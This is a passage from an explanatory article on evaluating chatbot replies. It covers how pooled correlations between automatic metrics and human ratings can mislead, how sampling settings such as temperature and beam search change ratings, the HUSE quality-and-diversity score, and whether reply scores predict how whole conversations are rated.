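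This is plausible, but different people rated the model replies and the human replies, and they answered different questions. Ghazarian, Galstyan and colleagues (2019), in *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings*, had asked 106 crowdworkers how appropriate each model reply was. For the human replies, 24 crowdworkers judged overall quality. A dull reply can still be appropriate, so the engagement metric was more likely to agree with ratings of quality than with ratings of appropriateness. The change of question may therefore explain part of the reversal.

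The combined metric, using mean engagement, reached a correlation of 0.61 on the whole pool, compared with 0.48 and 0.36 on the halves. Variation within the sources can't raise the pooled correlation above 0.48, so the rest must come from the gap between the sources. The paper doesn't list the averages for each source, but if marks and scores were equally spread out in both halves, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between the sources' averages on each measure would raise the correlation from 0.42, the average of the two halves, to 0.61.

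Ghazarian and colleagues take the pooled result as evidence that engagement improves a relevance metric. But by Pearson correlation, relevance alone did better than the combination on the model half of the replies, and engagement alone did better than the combination on the human half. Combining them makes sense for a chatbot that produces both off-topic and dull replies, but a single metric would work better for a chatbot with only one of these problems.

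The engagement metric may also have learned to recognise human writing. Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned it on 300 other DailyDialog pairs that crowdworkers had labelled as engaging or not. About half had human replies, mostly from engaging conversations, and the other half had replies from the same type of neural network, mostly not engaging. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the network's style. This one learned more than that, since it predicted marks among the human replies, but any ability to spot the network's replies would have raised its correlation on the mixed pool.

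### Narrow ranges and outliers

Correlations also fall when the replies differ less in quality, an effect called range restriction. This probably explained part of ADEM's drop on single sources. Researchers choose the range when they build a test. *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction* (2023) used one set in which every reply counted as good, because each was close in meaning to the reference reply, and another with 400 good replies and 200 bad ones. A metric could reach a high correlation on the second set just by separating good replies from bad ones, which would not help it on the first.

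At the system level, a single bad chatbot can have the same effect. Suppose four hypothetical chatbots have human averages of 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 and metric averages of 0.62, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.61. The correlation between the two sets of averages is 0. Adding a fifth chatbot, with a human average of 2.0 and a metric average of 0.30, raises it to 0.99, but the metric is no better at ranking the other four.

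*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes this problem in machine translation. In a yearly translation competition, the leading metrics had correlations as high as 0.9 with human judgment across all systems. The correlations were much lower among only the best few systems, and some were negative among the best four. Developers usually want to compare good systems, and the 0.9 figure doesn't apply to those comparisons.

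One remedy is pairwise accuracy, which *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) defines as the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as human raters. In the example above, the metric correctly orders three of the six pairs of good chatbots, or 50%, no better than guessing. Including the bad chatbot adds four easy pairs, and the metric gets all four right, so its accuracy rises to 70%. This is a much smaller distortion than a jump from 0 to 0.99, but the easy pairs still inflate its score.

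Adding human outputs can also lower a metric's correlation with human ratings, as it did in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), another translation study. A likely reason is that many metrics give higher scores to translations that resemble a reference, and a good human translator may word things quite differently. Raters then put the human translations at the top while the metric scores them lower, so the covariance between sources is small or even negative.

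### Three pools from the same conversations

Yeh and colleagues tested the same metrics on three sets of replies to DailyDialog conversations: Ghazarian and colleagues' mixed pool, the test set for a metric called HolisticEval, and a set that Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020) collected for *GRADE*. The *GRADE* replies came from two models that use the Transformer design, as today's language models do. The other two sets include replies from older LSTM networks, which generally write worse ones.

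| | Mixed pool | HolisticEval pool | GRADE pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of replies | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| Sources | People, LSTM | LSTM | Two Transformer models |
| Length of context | 1 utterance | 1 utterance | 2 utterances |
| Raters judged | Appropriateness or overall quality | Coherence | Coherence |
| **Pearson correlation with marks** | | | |
| USL-H | 0.688 | 0.486 | 0.108 |
| USR | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.057 |
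| GRADE | 0.600 | 0.678 | 0.278 |
| DEB | 0.516 | 0.584 | 0.337 |
| Engagement metric | 0.429 | −0.033 | −0.133 |

USL-H, which combines scores for whether a reply is understandable, sensible and specific, was the best metric in the mixed pool. In the GRADE pool, neither its correlation nor USR's was significantly different from zero. A developer who chose either metric because of its result on the mixed pool would have learned almost nothing from its scores about the two Transformer models.

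The lack of human replies can't fully explain the lower correlations in the GRADE pool, because the HolisticEval pool has none either and USR did as well there as in the mixed pool. Range restriction also can't fully explain them. By the formula given for ADEM, the spread of the marks would have to shrink to about a ninth of its original size for range restriction alone to lower USL-H's correlation from 0.688 to 0.108. The GRADE pool had 8 to 10 raters per reply, compared with three in the mixed pool, which should have made its marks more reliable and its correlations higher.

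The kind of mistake in the replies probably matters too. USR and USL-H learned to judge relevance by telling true replies from random ones, which are nearly always off topic. GRADE learned to reject wrong replies that resemble the right one, and DEB's training data included irrelevant replies people wrote to mislead a metric. GRADE and DEB held up best in the GRADE pool. When Huang and colleagues retrained GRADE with random wrong replies, its average correlation on this pool fell from 0.281 to 0.215. But they developed GRADE alongside these ratings, which may have given it an advantage.

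The engagement metric depends most clearly on human replies. It worked only in the mixed pool, which fits its correlation of 0.06 on the model half. But raters in the other two pools judged coherence, which an engagement metric isn't designed to predict.

Some metrics also work better on one kind of model than another. Yeh and colleagues calculated separate correlations for generative and retrieval models. USR reached 0.40 on retrieved replies but only 0.13 on generated ones. FlowScore, which follows how information develops over a conversation, had a correlation of −0.06 on retrieved replies and 0.24 on generated ones. Adding another retrieval model to a pool could therefore make USR look better and FlowScore look worse.

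The GRADE pool is also the one with only two systems, so every system-level correlation has to be +1 or −1. The sign shows only whether the metric ranked the two systems in the same order as the raters, which would happen half the time by chance. Of 22 metrics, 9 had a correlation of +1 and 13 had −1. The metrics USR, USL-H and GRADE were among the 13, but all three had +1 on another dataset with the same two types of model.

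### Raters who see human and model texts together

So far the marks have stayed fixed while the pool changed. In a real study, changing the pool can also change the marks, because people may judge a text differently after seeing a better or worse one.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested this with short stories in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They used 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with one story by a human and one by GPT-2, and cut the stories to at most 150 words. Three crowdworkers rated each story from 1 to 5. Some workers saw only human stories, others only GPT-2 stories, and a third group saw both stories for a prompt side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later.

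| Raters and stories | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories only (three separate days) | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.37 to 3.73 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories only | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side: human | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers: human | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers: GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

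When workers saw only one kind of story, they rated GPT-2's almost as highly as the human ones, and on one of the three days its average for relevance was only 0.02 lower. When they saw the two kinds side by side, the gap grew to 0.79, mainly because they gave GPT-2 lower marks while their marks for the human stories stayed roughly the same. Grammar ratings hardly differed between the two in any condition, which is reasonable because GPT-2 makes few grammatical mistakes.

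Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to raters becoming more generous when they see only incoherent stories. The teachers didn't need the direct comparison, but they had already read 200 human stories when they started on GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

The size of this gap affects how valid a metric appears. With equal numbers of human and model stories, a program that only detects human authorship would have a correlation of about 0.30 with individual workers' marks for relevance if the workers had seen the stories side by side. If they had seen the same stories separately, the correlation would be between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the day.

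In this study, side-by-side ratings were closer to the teachers' ratings, so they were probably more valid. That may not hold for every pool. An adequate chat reply could get a low mark only because it appeared next to an unusually witty one that the chatbot's users would never see. Chat replies are also much shorter than these stories, so raters may need less help to spot their flaws.

The result raises a doubt about the pool of 600 chat replies. Each of its two groups of raters saw only one kind of reply, so a 3 for a model reply may not mean the same as a 3 for a human one. Standardising each rater's marks, as Ji and colleagues did with whole conversations, works only if every rater sees a similar mix. Here it would set each rater's average to zero and remove the difference between the average marks for human and model replies.

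### When models write as well as people

Most of these pools date from a time when human replies were clearly better than model replies. GPT-3's replies, however, were already rated more appropriate than human ones under five of Lee and colleagues' six sets of guidelines. If human and model replies have the same average rating, the covariance between the two groups is zero, and a metric can no longer raise its correlation by scoring human writing higher. If the model's replies are rated better, scoring human writing higher lowers the correlation, which would be −0.5 with the numbers from the first example. This is a risk for metrics such as RUBER and USR, which were trained to treat the human reply as the right answer.

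Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, studied a pool in which the human and model replies were close in quality. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote an alternative to each of the character's 23 lines in a scripted negotiation exercise. At each turn, participants chose the reply that fitted better, then rated both on six scales. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of the turns.

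Lu and colleagues report no significant difference between the average ratings of human and model replies on five of the six scales, including overall quality. The model scored higher on the sixth, which measured how well the reply used background knowledge. Yet at 20 of the 23 turns, most participants preferred the human reply. The share who preferred the model's reply ranged from 5% to 68% across turns.

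These results may conflict less than they seem to. The statistical model used to compare the averages also allowed the gap between human and model replies to change over the conversation, so the comparison may describe only the start of the conversation. For overall quality, model replies fell by 0.029 points per turn relative to human replies, or about 0.6 points on a five-point scale from the first turn to the last. Human and model replies would have been of similar quality in a pool taken from the early turns, but the human replies would have been better in one taken from the later turns.

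The qualities that predict a good mark may also have changed. In this study, overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting a reply was (0.66), and less with how well it fitted the context (0.57) and how natural it sounded (0.50). Engagement also predicted quality better than relevance did among Ghazarian and colleagues' human replies. A metric that mainly catches off-topic replies will catch few in such pools. The same applies to whole conversations with few faults. *MEDAL* (2025) found that language models recognised faultless dialogues in its multilingual benchmark about as well as human experts, but were worse at identifying faults.

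Correlations from different years are therefore hard to compare. A metric with a correlation of 0.3 on replies from two strong models may be better than one with 0.5 on a mixture of human replies and nonsense. Determining which is better requires testing both on the same pool of replies.

### Reporting each source separately

Phy, Zhao and Aizawa (2020), who introduced the USL-H metric in *Deconstruct to Reconstruct a Configurable Evaluation Metric for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, argue that a test of metrics needs "a mix of good and bad responses". A test with only good replies can't show whether a metric would catch a bad one, and the narrow range of quality would make even a good metric look weak.

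The pool built to test USL-H was better designed than the mixture of 600. For each of 50 contexts, it had replies from two retrieval systems, two generative models and a person. The same four volunteers judged all five replies to a context and answered the same questions about each. The best version of USL-H had a correlation of 0.70 with their overall marks, almost the same as the 0.71 listed for human raters. But this correlation pools replies from all five sources, so a developer can't tell from it whether USL-H can distinguish two replies from the same model.

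Researchers can keep the bad replies and still check whether a metric does more than separate good models from bad ones by reporting the correlation within each source next to the pooled one. On ConvAI2, a dataset of conversations between people with assigned characters, Huang and colleagues found correlations for GRADE of 0.54, 0.61, 0.50 and 0.49 within four models. Yeh and colleagues later found a pooled correlation of 0.57 for the same dataset. GRADE's scores clearly also tracked differences between replies from the same model. ADEM, which had failed its leave-one-out test on single sources, had correlations of −0.02 and 0.06 for the two of these models on which Huang and colleagues tested it.

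It would also help to publish each source's share of the pool and the average and standard deviation of its marks and metric scores. With these figures and the within-source correlations, readers could use the covariance formula to calculate the metric's correlation with the marks for a different mix. They could leave out the human replies, for example, with a few lines of arithmetic and no new ratings.

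Calculating a separate correlation for each source leaves fewer replies for each one. Huang and colleagues had 150 replies per model, so a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.44. With the 50 replies per source that Phy and colleagues had, the interval would run from 0.02 to 0.53. A study of that size can instead subtract each source's average mark and average score from the marks and scores of its replies, then calculate one correlation across all 250 replies. This removes the differences between the sources' averages, but it can hide the fact that a metric works on one model and fails on another.

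Low correlations within a source also need careful interpretation, because the range of quality is usually narrower and the noise ceiling lower than across sources. Sampling several replies from the same model at different settings can widen the range without adding another source.

Contexts can distort a pooled correlation in the same way as sources, because some messages are easier to answer well than others. Organisers of translation competitions check for this with dummy metrics called sentinels, which are given only part of the information. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) reports results for one that was given the text to be translated but not the translation. It scored 0.262 and ranked 13th on one measure of agreement with human ratings, and scored exactly 0 on two others. Without the translation, it could not assess quality, so it presumably scored above zero by predicting which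 texts were hard to translate. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) likewise cites evidence that pooling all items, or grouping them only by system, can be unfair to some metrics.

For chat, an equivalent sentinel would read the user's message and ignore the reply. Comparing only replies to the same context would reduce its score to zero, but would again mix replies from different sources. When every source has answered every context, as in Phy and colleagues' pool, researchers can subtract both the source averages and the context averages before calculating the correlation.

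## How sampling settings change the scores

Even when all the replies in a pool come from one model, their ratings depend on the sampling settings. A language model calculates how likely each word (or piece of a word) is to come next. A separate procedure uses the sampling settings to pick one and add it to the reply, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Changing these settings can affect human ratings as much as changing the model.

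### From probabilities to a reply

The simplest rule, greedy choice, always takes the most probable next word, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "Try" 0.4, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "I" and 0.9 after "Try". Greedy choice starts with "I", so its reply has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the best reply starting with "Try" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Beam search can avoid this by extending several unfinished replies at once and keeping the most probable ones at each step. Both methods normally give the same reply to the same context.

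Sampling instead draws each word at random, so that more probable words come up more often. Temperature controls how much more often. The model gives each word *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At *T* = 1, these are the probabilities the model learned. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each of them to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Take the user whose sister is visiting, and suppose the model has written "You could make" and has only three possible next words:

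| Next word | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| curry | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| soup | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

For *T* = 0.5, we square the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divide each by their sum, 0.46. The effect builds up over a reply. If the model faced the same three probabilities ten times in a row, it would pick the top word every time in 0.6% of replies at *T* = 1 and 8.6% at *T* = 0.5.

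Two other settings remove improbable words before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable words, so *k* = 2 removes soup and rescales the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top words whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.5, only pasta remains, and with *p* = 0.8, pasta and curry do. Nucleus sampling therefore keeps many words when the probability is spread widely and few when one word is almost sure to come next.

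### One model, four systems

Mehri and Eskenazi used such settings to create the Topical-Chat replies on which they tested their metric USR. They trained a single model and gave it 60 contexts. For each context, they collected one reply with greedy choice and three with nucleus sampling, then added the original human reply and a newly written one. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply. These are the average scores:

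| Source | Overall quality (1–5) | Fits the context (1–3) | Interesting (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human reply | 4.80 | 2.93 | 2.90 |
| Original human reply | 4.25 | 2.72 | 2.64 |
| Greedy choice | 2.76 | 2.13 | 1.94 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.3 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.7 | 2.39 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than all three nucleus settings, even on how interesting its replies were. Mehri and Eskenazi warn against concluding that it is the better method, because they hadn't tuned the nucleus settings and only wanted replies of varying quality. They suggest that the new human replies scored higher than the original ones because the people writing the new replies knew each would be rated separately, while the original speakers cared more about the whole conversation.

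The gap of about 2 points between people and the model accounts for 95% of the variance in this table's six overall averages. A program that only detected human authorship would therefore have a system-level correlation of 0.98 with those averages. USR's perfect ranking required more than detecting authorship, but two of the averages differ by only 0.01. A second group of raters could easily have reversed them, so USR was partly lucky to get that pair right.

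### Telling a better setting from a lucky draw

When a study samples only one reply per context, a setting can get a high average because it is good or because it happened to produce good replies. Sampling several replies per context separates these explanations. Suppose one setting's three replies to a context score 5, 4 and 3, and another's score 4, 3 and 2. The differences within each group show how much scores vary by chance, and the averages of 4 and 3 show the difference between the settings. With only one reply from each, the setting with the lower average would have tied or won in three of the nine possible pairings.

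If the replies that a setting gives to the same context have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two settings' averages has a standard error from sampling of

√(2σ² / *nm*)

where *n* is the number of contexts and *m* the number of replies per context. With 60 contexts, one reply each and a σ of 1 point, the 95% margin of error is ±0.36. Five replies per context would reduce it to ±0.16. The three nucleus settings above were at most 0.11 apart, so the data can't show which was best. Greedy choice's lead over them is less likely to come from a lucky draw, partly because greedy choice would give the same replies again.

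Rating one reply to each of 300 contexts gives a more precise estimate of the average score than rating five replies to each of 60, because scores also vary between contexts. But a study with one reply per context can't measure how much replies to the same context vary.

In *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, Kong and Lin (2026) ran 245 simulated social interactions at four temperatures. Moving between mid-range temperatures changed the outcome for 16% to 17% of the individual goals, from achieved to missed or the reverse, although the average success rate hardly changed. They take this as evidence that temperature substantially alters the quality of an interaction. But two runs at the same temperature would also differ on some goals, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the 16% to 17% is due to temperature.

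Another useful check is to compare settings that should give identical results. In *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs*, Furniturewala, Jaidka and Sharma (2024) had two versions of Llama 3 write replies in human conversations and measured how closely these resembled the real human replies in features such as politeness, empathy and length. Top-k sampling with *k* = 1 and nucleus sampling with *p* = 0 both leave only the most probable word, so they should match greedy choice exactly, but their similarity scores were 1.6% and 2.4% higher, respectively. Something other than the sampling method probably caused these differences. It could also explain the gains over greedy choice of 1.9% at *p* = 0.6 and 2.5% at *p* = 0.7, which led the researchers to recommend a low *p* for nucleus sampling.

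### Meena and BlenderBot

In 2020, sampling settings made a large difference to the scores of the best open-domain chatbots. Google's researchers judged Meena by sensibleness, the percentage of replies that made sense in context, and specificity, the percentage that also related closely to that context. They averaged the two into a score called SSA. Meena chose its replies by sample-and-rank, which draws *N* complete replies at random and uses the one with the highest probability.

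*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* compares sampling with beam search on the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Most of the top ten beam-search replies were versions of the odd statement that the speaker doesn't like the ocean but loves it. Sampling produced ten different replies, on subjects including snorkelling, the smell of the sea and growing up in a desert. The example suggests that beam search was repetitive, but the researchers had no ratings of its replies, so it doesn't show how much beam search would have lowered sensibleness or specificity.

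They found that increasing *N*, the number of replies drawn, from 1 to 20 raised SSA by about 10 points. Increasing it from 20 to 400 made the replies less sensible and had little effect on specificity. This may be because the best of 400 draws is closer to the most probable reply, which beam search also looks for.

Sampling only from the 40 most likely words and raising the temperature from 0.88 to 1 increased SSA from 72% to 74%. Adding a rule against repeating earlier turns raised SSA to 79% in live conversations. People scored 86%, so these two changes closed half the gap without further training. The increase from 72% to 74% is less certain, because when the researchers evaluated the same model seven times with new replies, SSA had a standard deviation of 2 points on fixed contexts and 1 point in conversations.

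Facebook's BlenderBot used beam search, which tended to produce short replies, so its developers tried setting a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). In self-chats, people preferred the version with the minimum 83% to 17%. In conversations with people, according to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot tied with Meena at 50–50 without the minimum and won 75–25 with it. Against conversations between two humans, it went from losing 79–21 to almost tying at 51–49.

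The minimum length raised the average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18 in conversations between people. Some of the gain may therefore come from raters favouring longer text, as in the study by Smith and colleagues. With the minimum in place, beam search did about as well as top-k sampling and sample-and-rank, so its poor reputation may have been partly due to short replies.

The setting also seems to have changed which kind of model won. A small generative model lost 67–33 to a retrieval model without the minimum reply length, but won 71–29 with it. Although the first comparison used self-chats and the second used conversations with people, the researchers attribute the reversal mainly to the longer replies.

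These results also show the limits of perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts the next word in real conversations. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. BlenderBot had the same perplexity with and without the minimum length, because perplexity depends only on the model's probabilities. Across versions of Meena, perplexity predicted SSA very well, with an *R*² of 0.93 in conversations, but all those versions used the same settings. A developer who also changes the settings can't rely on perplexity to predict the ratings.

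### What one reply can't reveal

Ratings of single replies can also favour sampling settings that produce safe, generic replies, because a rater who sees only one reply can't tell that the model gives it everywhere. The Meena researchers illustrated the problem with GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot.

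Asking about specificity distinguished GenericBot from DialoGPT, since none of GenericBot's replies were specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. But specificity scores don't show whether a model always gives the same good, specific reply to a given context. The Meena researchers chose not to measure this kind of diversity. They argued that a chatbot's first reply matters most in conversation, and that measuring diversity would require judging a set of replies.

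That is a fair argument for a single exchange, but people notice habits when they talk to a chatbot often. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times and "lot of fun" 39 times. In the same number of utterances, people used the first phrase 6 times and never used the second. Its developers trained another version to avoid overused phrases, which reduced the counts to 60 and 18. When people chose which chatbot they would rather talk to, this version beat Meena by only 64–36, while the original won 75–25. The developers think raters missed the benefit because they judged short conversations separately. Showing a rater one whole conversation instead of one reply therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

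### HUSE

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed a score that accounts for both quality and diversity. The score is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier at telling a model's replies from human ones, when half the replies come from each. A score of 1 means the classifier can only guess, and 0 means it is always right.

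Suppose people choose equally among ten good replies to a message, while a model always gives the first of them. Because all ten are good, a human rater can only guess which replies came from the model, which gives a score of 1. A classifier that takes the model's habit into account would attribute the first reply to the model and the other nine to people. It would be wrong only when a person gave the first reply, which is 5% of all cases, so the score would be 0.1.

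Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each reply, its probability among people and its probability for the model. Suppose people answer a message with "That sounds nice" 2% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time. The chance that a person wrote a given copy is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10), or one in six, so the classifier should attribute it to the model even though nothing about the reply itself looks wrong.

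The model can supply its own probability, but nobody knows the human one. The researchers estimate it by asking 20 crowdworkers how typical the reply is and averaging their answers. On Reddit sentences, these averages had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences really occurred. The full procedure, called HUSE, is:

1. Collect about 100 human replies and 100 model replies.
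2. For each reply, record the average typicality rating and the logarithm of the model's probability, divided by the reply's length.
3. Guess the source of each reply from the 16 other replies with the most similar pair of numbers.
4. Double the error rate.

Running the same procedure with only the human ratings gives a score for quality, HUSE-Q. Any further drop when the model's probabilities are added must come from a lack of diversity, so HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. These are the results for a chatbot trained on Reddit:

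| Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature to 0.7 made the chatbot almost indistinguishable from people when judged by human ratings alone, but slightly easier to tell apart than before when the model's probabilities were included. The lower temperature improved quality but reduced diversity by about as much, and ordinary ratings would have shown only the improvement.

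HUSE needs about 20 raters per reply, or 4,000 ratings for each setting tested. It can show that a model is bad but can't certify that it is good, because a classifier with better information might still find differences. It also requires the probability of each finished reply, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. Even a developer with full access would struggle to calculate this probability for a model that reasons before answering, since many lines of reasoning can lead to the same reply. The Meena researchers considered such methods too complex to be practical.

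Hashimoto and colleagues also weighted quality and diversity equally, which not every developer would want. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing weights. They rule out a setting only if another is better under every way of combining the measures that respects their order and scale, so a setting with higher quality and one with more diversity can both remain. They applied this method to five ways of generating text with the model Qwen 2.5-7B, using one automatic score and two sets of human ratings, and none of the five clearly beat human writing. The method doesn't need the probability of each reply, but it often leaves developers to choose among several settings.

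### Temperature in recent models

In the HUSE experiments, models sampled at a temperature of 1 showed almost no lack of diversity, and Hashimoto and colleagues concluded that human ratings were adequate for them. That conclusion may no longer hold. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a language model answered rating questions from a linguistics experiment many times at a temperature of 1. Its answers were nearly always the same, and in some conditions identical. Temperature only rescales the model's existing probabilities, so it changes little if nearly all the probability is on one answer. A rating leaves less room for variation than a chat reply, but evaluators shouldn't assume that a temperature of 1 guarantees variety.

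Kong and Lin measured how temperature affects scores on common tests, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. GPT-4 models judged the replies on the first two tests below, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge preferred Llama's replies to another model's, corrected for length, and MT-Bench scores short conversations out of 10. The third test consists of school maths problems.

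| Setting | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 22.9% | 7.79 | 77.2% |
| *T* = 0.5 | 23.6% | 7.79 | 69.5% |
| *T* = 0.7 | 25.7% | 7.83 | 69.1% |
| *T* = 1.0 | 23.4% | 7.61 | 62.4% |
| *T* = 1.5 | 8.6% | 6.76 | 45.2% |

On AlpacaEval, scores at temperatures up to 1 differed by no more than the margin of error, which is about 4 points in the paper's comparisons. The score was clearly worse only at a temperature of 1.5. In maths, however, each rise in temperature lowered the score, which fell by 15 points between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1.

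Newer models may be less sensitive to temperature. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,094 factual questions. The share of complete answers differed by less than half a percentage point between temperatures of 0 and 1, and the models ranked in the same order. These are averages, so individual answers may still have changed, and answers to factual questions can vary less than chat replies.

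High temperatures can also make raters and judges look better than they are. In *Before and After Temperature* (2026), three people ranked replies generated at three temperatures, including 1.5, and were told to prioritise coherence. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.77. Two language-model judges ranked the same kind of replies and almost never put 1.5 first. But if raters always put one temperature last and ordered the other two at random, their average correlation would still be 0.75. The three people could therefore have recognised the incoherent replies but had little idea which of the others was better.

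A judge's measured accuracy can also depend on the temperature used to generate the replies. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had GPT-2 answer 100 questions at three temperatures and compared two small language models' scores for the replies with those of nine people. Scores from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with the human scores at 0.31 for the low temperature, 0.44 for the medium and 0.18 for the high. With 100 replies per temperature, even the largest of these differences is only borderline statistically significant.

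Its average error followed a different pattern, falling from 22 points out of 100 at the low temperature to 15 at the high one. The judge was therefore closest to the human scores where it was worst at predicting their order. This would make sense if most of the high-temperature replies were bad, since everyone would give them similarly low scores. (A judge's own temperature matters as well, and *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports that raising it made individual scores less stable.)

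### Settings that evaluators can't control

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose and publish all its settings, but this is becoming harder with commercial models. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide for Amazon's cloud developers, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a nucleus size, but not both. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, lists temperature, nucleus and top-k settings as no longer supported for the later Claude Opus 4.7. Users can instead choose how much effort the model puts into a reply. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, written for programmers, says that some reasoning models ignore temperature.

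According to OpenRouter, Opus 4.7 ignores sampling settings such as temperature. An evaluator could therefore set the temperature to 0 and report it in a paper without learning that it had no effect. Evaluators can check whether the replies vary by sending the same context several times. If the replies differ, the evaluator needs to rate more than one of them, and can report the spread of the ratings along with the model version, the effort level and the date.

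## Whether good replies add up to a good conversation

A developer who scores replies one at a time usually wants to know how a chatbot does in whole conversations. The common shortcut is to average the reply scores. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) uses this shortcut and cites several earlier papers that did the same, including the ADEM paper and one by Yeh and colleagues.

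Scores for single replies can stand in for a score of the whole conversation only if people's opinion of a conversation follows the average quality of its replies. If the replies come from a test with fixed contexts, they must also be about as good as those the chatbot would give in its own conversations.

### The evidence for averaging

The best result for averaging comes from the 297 replies that crowdworkers rated for the engagement metric. The replies came from 50 conversations in ConvAI, a chatbot competition in which participants had rated how engaging each whole conversation was, from 0 to 5. The crowdworkers saw only one message and the reply to it. Ghazarian and colleagues combined the reply ratings for each conversation in three ways and correlated the results with the participants' ratings:

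| Score for the conversation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of its replies | 0.85 |
| Highest-rated reply | 0.72 |
| Lowest-rated reply | 0.49 |

Different people rated the replies and the conversations, so one person's general impression can't have produced the 0.85. But the comparison favors the average score over the lowest score. With about six replies per conversation and five raters per reply, the average draws on about 30 ratings and the lowest score on only five. The lowest-rated reply is also more likely than the others to have had harsh raters. The lowest score could therefore predict a conversation's rating less well than the average does, even if people do judge a conversation by its worst moment.

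A bigger problem is that 25 of the conversations were between two people and 25 were between a person and a bot. As with mixed pools of replies, this difference alone could produce a high correlation. Suppose all the bot conversations score 0, while the human ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. The average reply rating is 2 in bot conversations and 3.5 in human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Even if reply ratings and conversation ratings are unrelated within both groups, the overall correlation would be 0.78.

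The zeros in this example are realistic, since 1,690 of the 2,049 rated conversations in the competition data scored 0, and most of the competition's conversations were with bots. The 0.85 correlation may still partly reflect a real relationship within each group, but measuring its strength would require separate correlations for the two groups.

Ghazarian and colleagues also gave every reply the score of its whole conversation and compared these scores with the crowdworkers' ratings. The correlation was 0.60. It is lower because replies in the same conversation differ from one another. If all conversations are about equally long, and *s* is the share of the variance in reply ratings that lies between conversations, then

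0.60 = 0.85 × √*s*

so *s* is 0.50. The other half of the variance lies between replies in the same conversation, and a conversation score can't account for any of it.

The researchers used this result to justify training their engagement metric on conversation scores, because the competition had no engagement ratings for single replies. If a conversation scored 2 or less, they labelled every reply in it as not engaging, including any that were witty.

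### Conversations with a single chatbot

The 2022 study avoids the mixture of people and bots. Its main data are spoken conversations between Alexa users and one chatbot, which the users rated from 1 to 5. Annotators later read the transcripts, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and gave the conversation their own rating. A program also estimated from the users' words and voices how positive they sounded. The table shows the Pearson correlations for averages over each conversation:

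| | Annotators' rating | User's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness of replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Users' sentiment | 0.48 | 0.38 |

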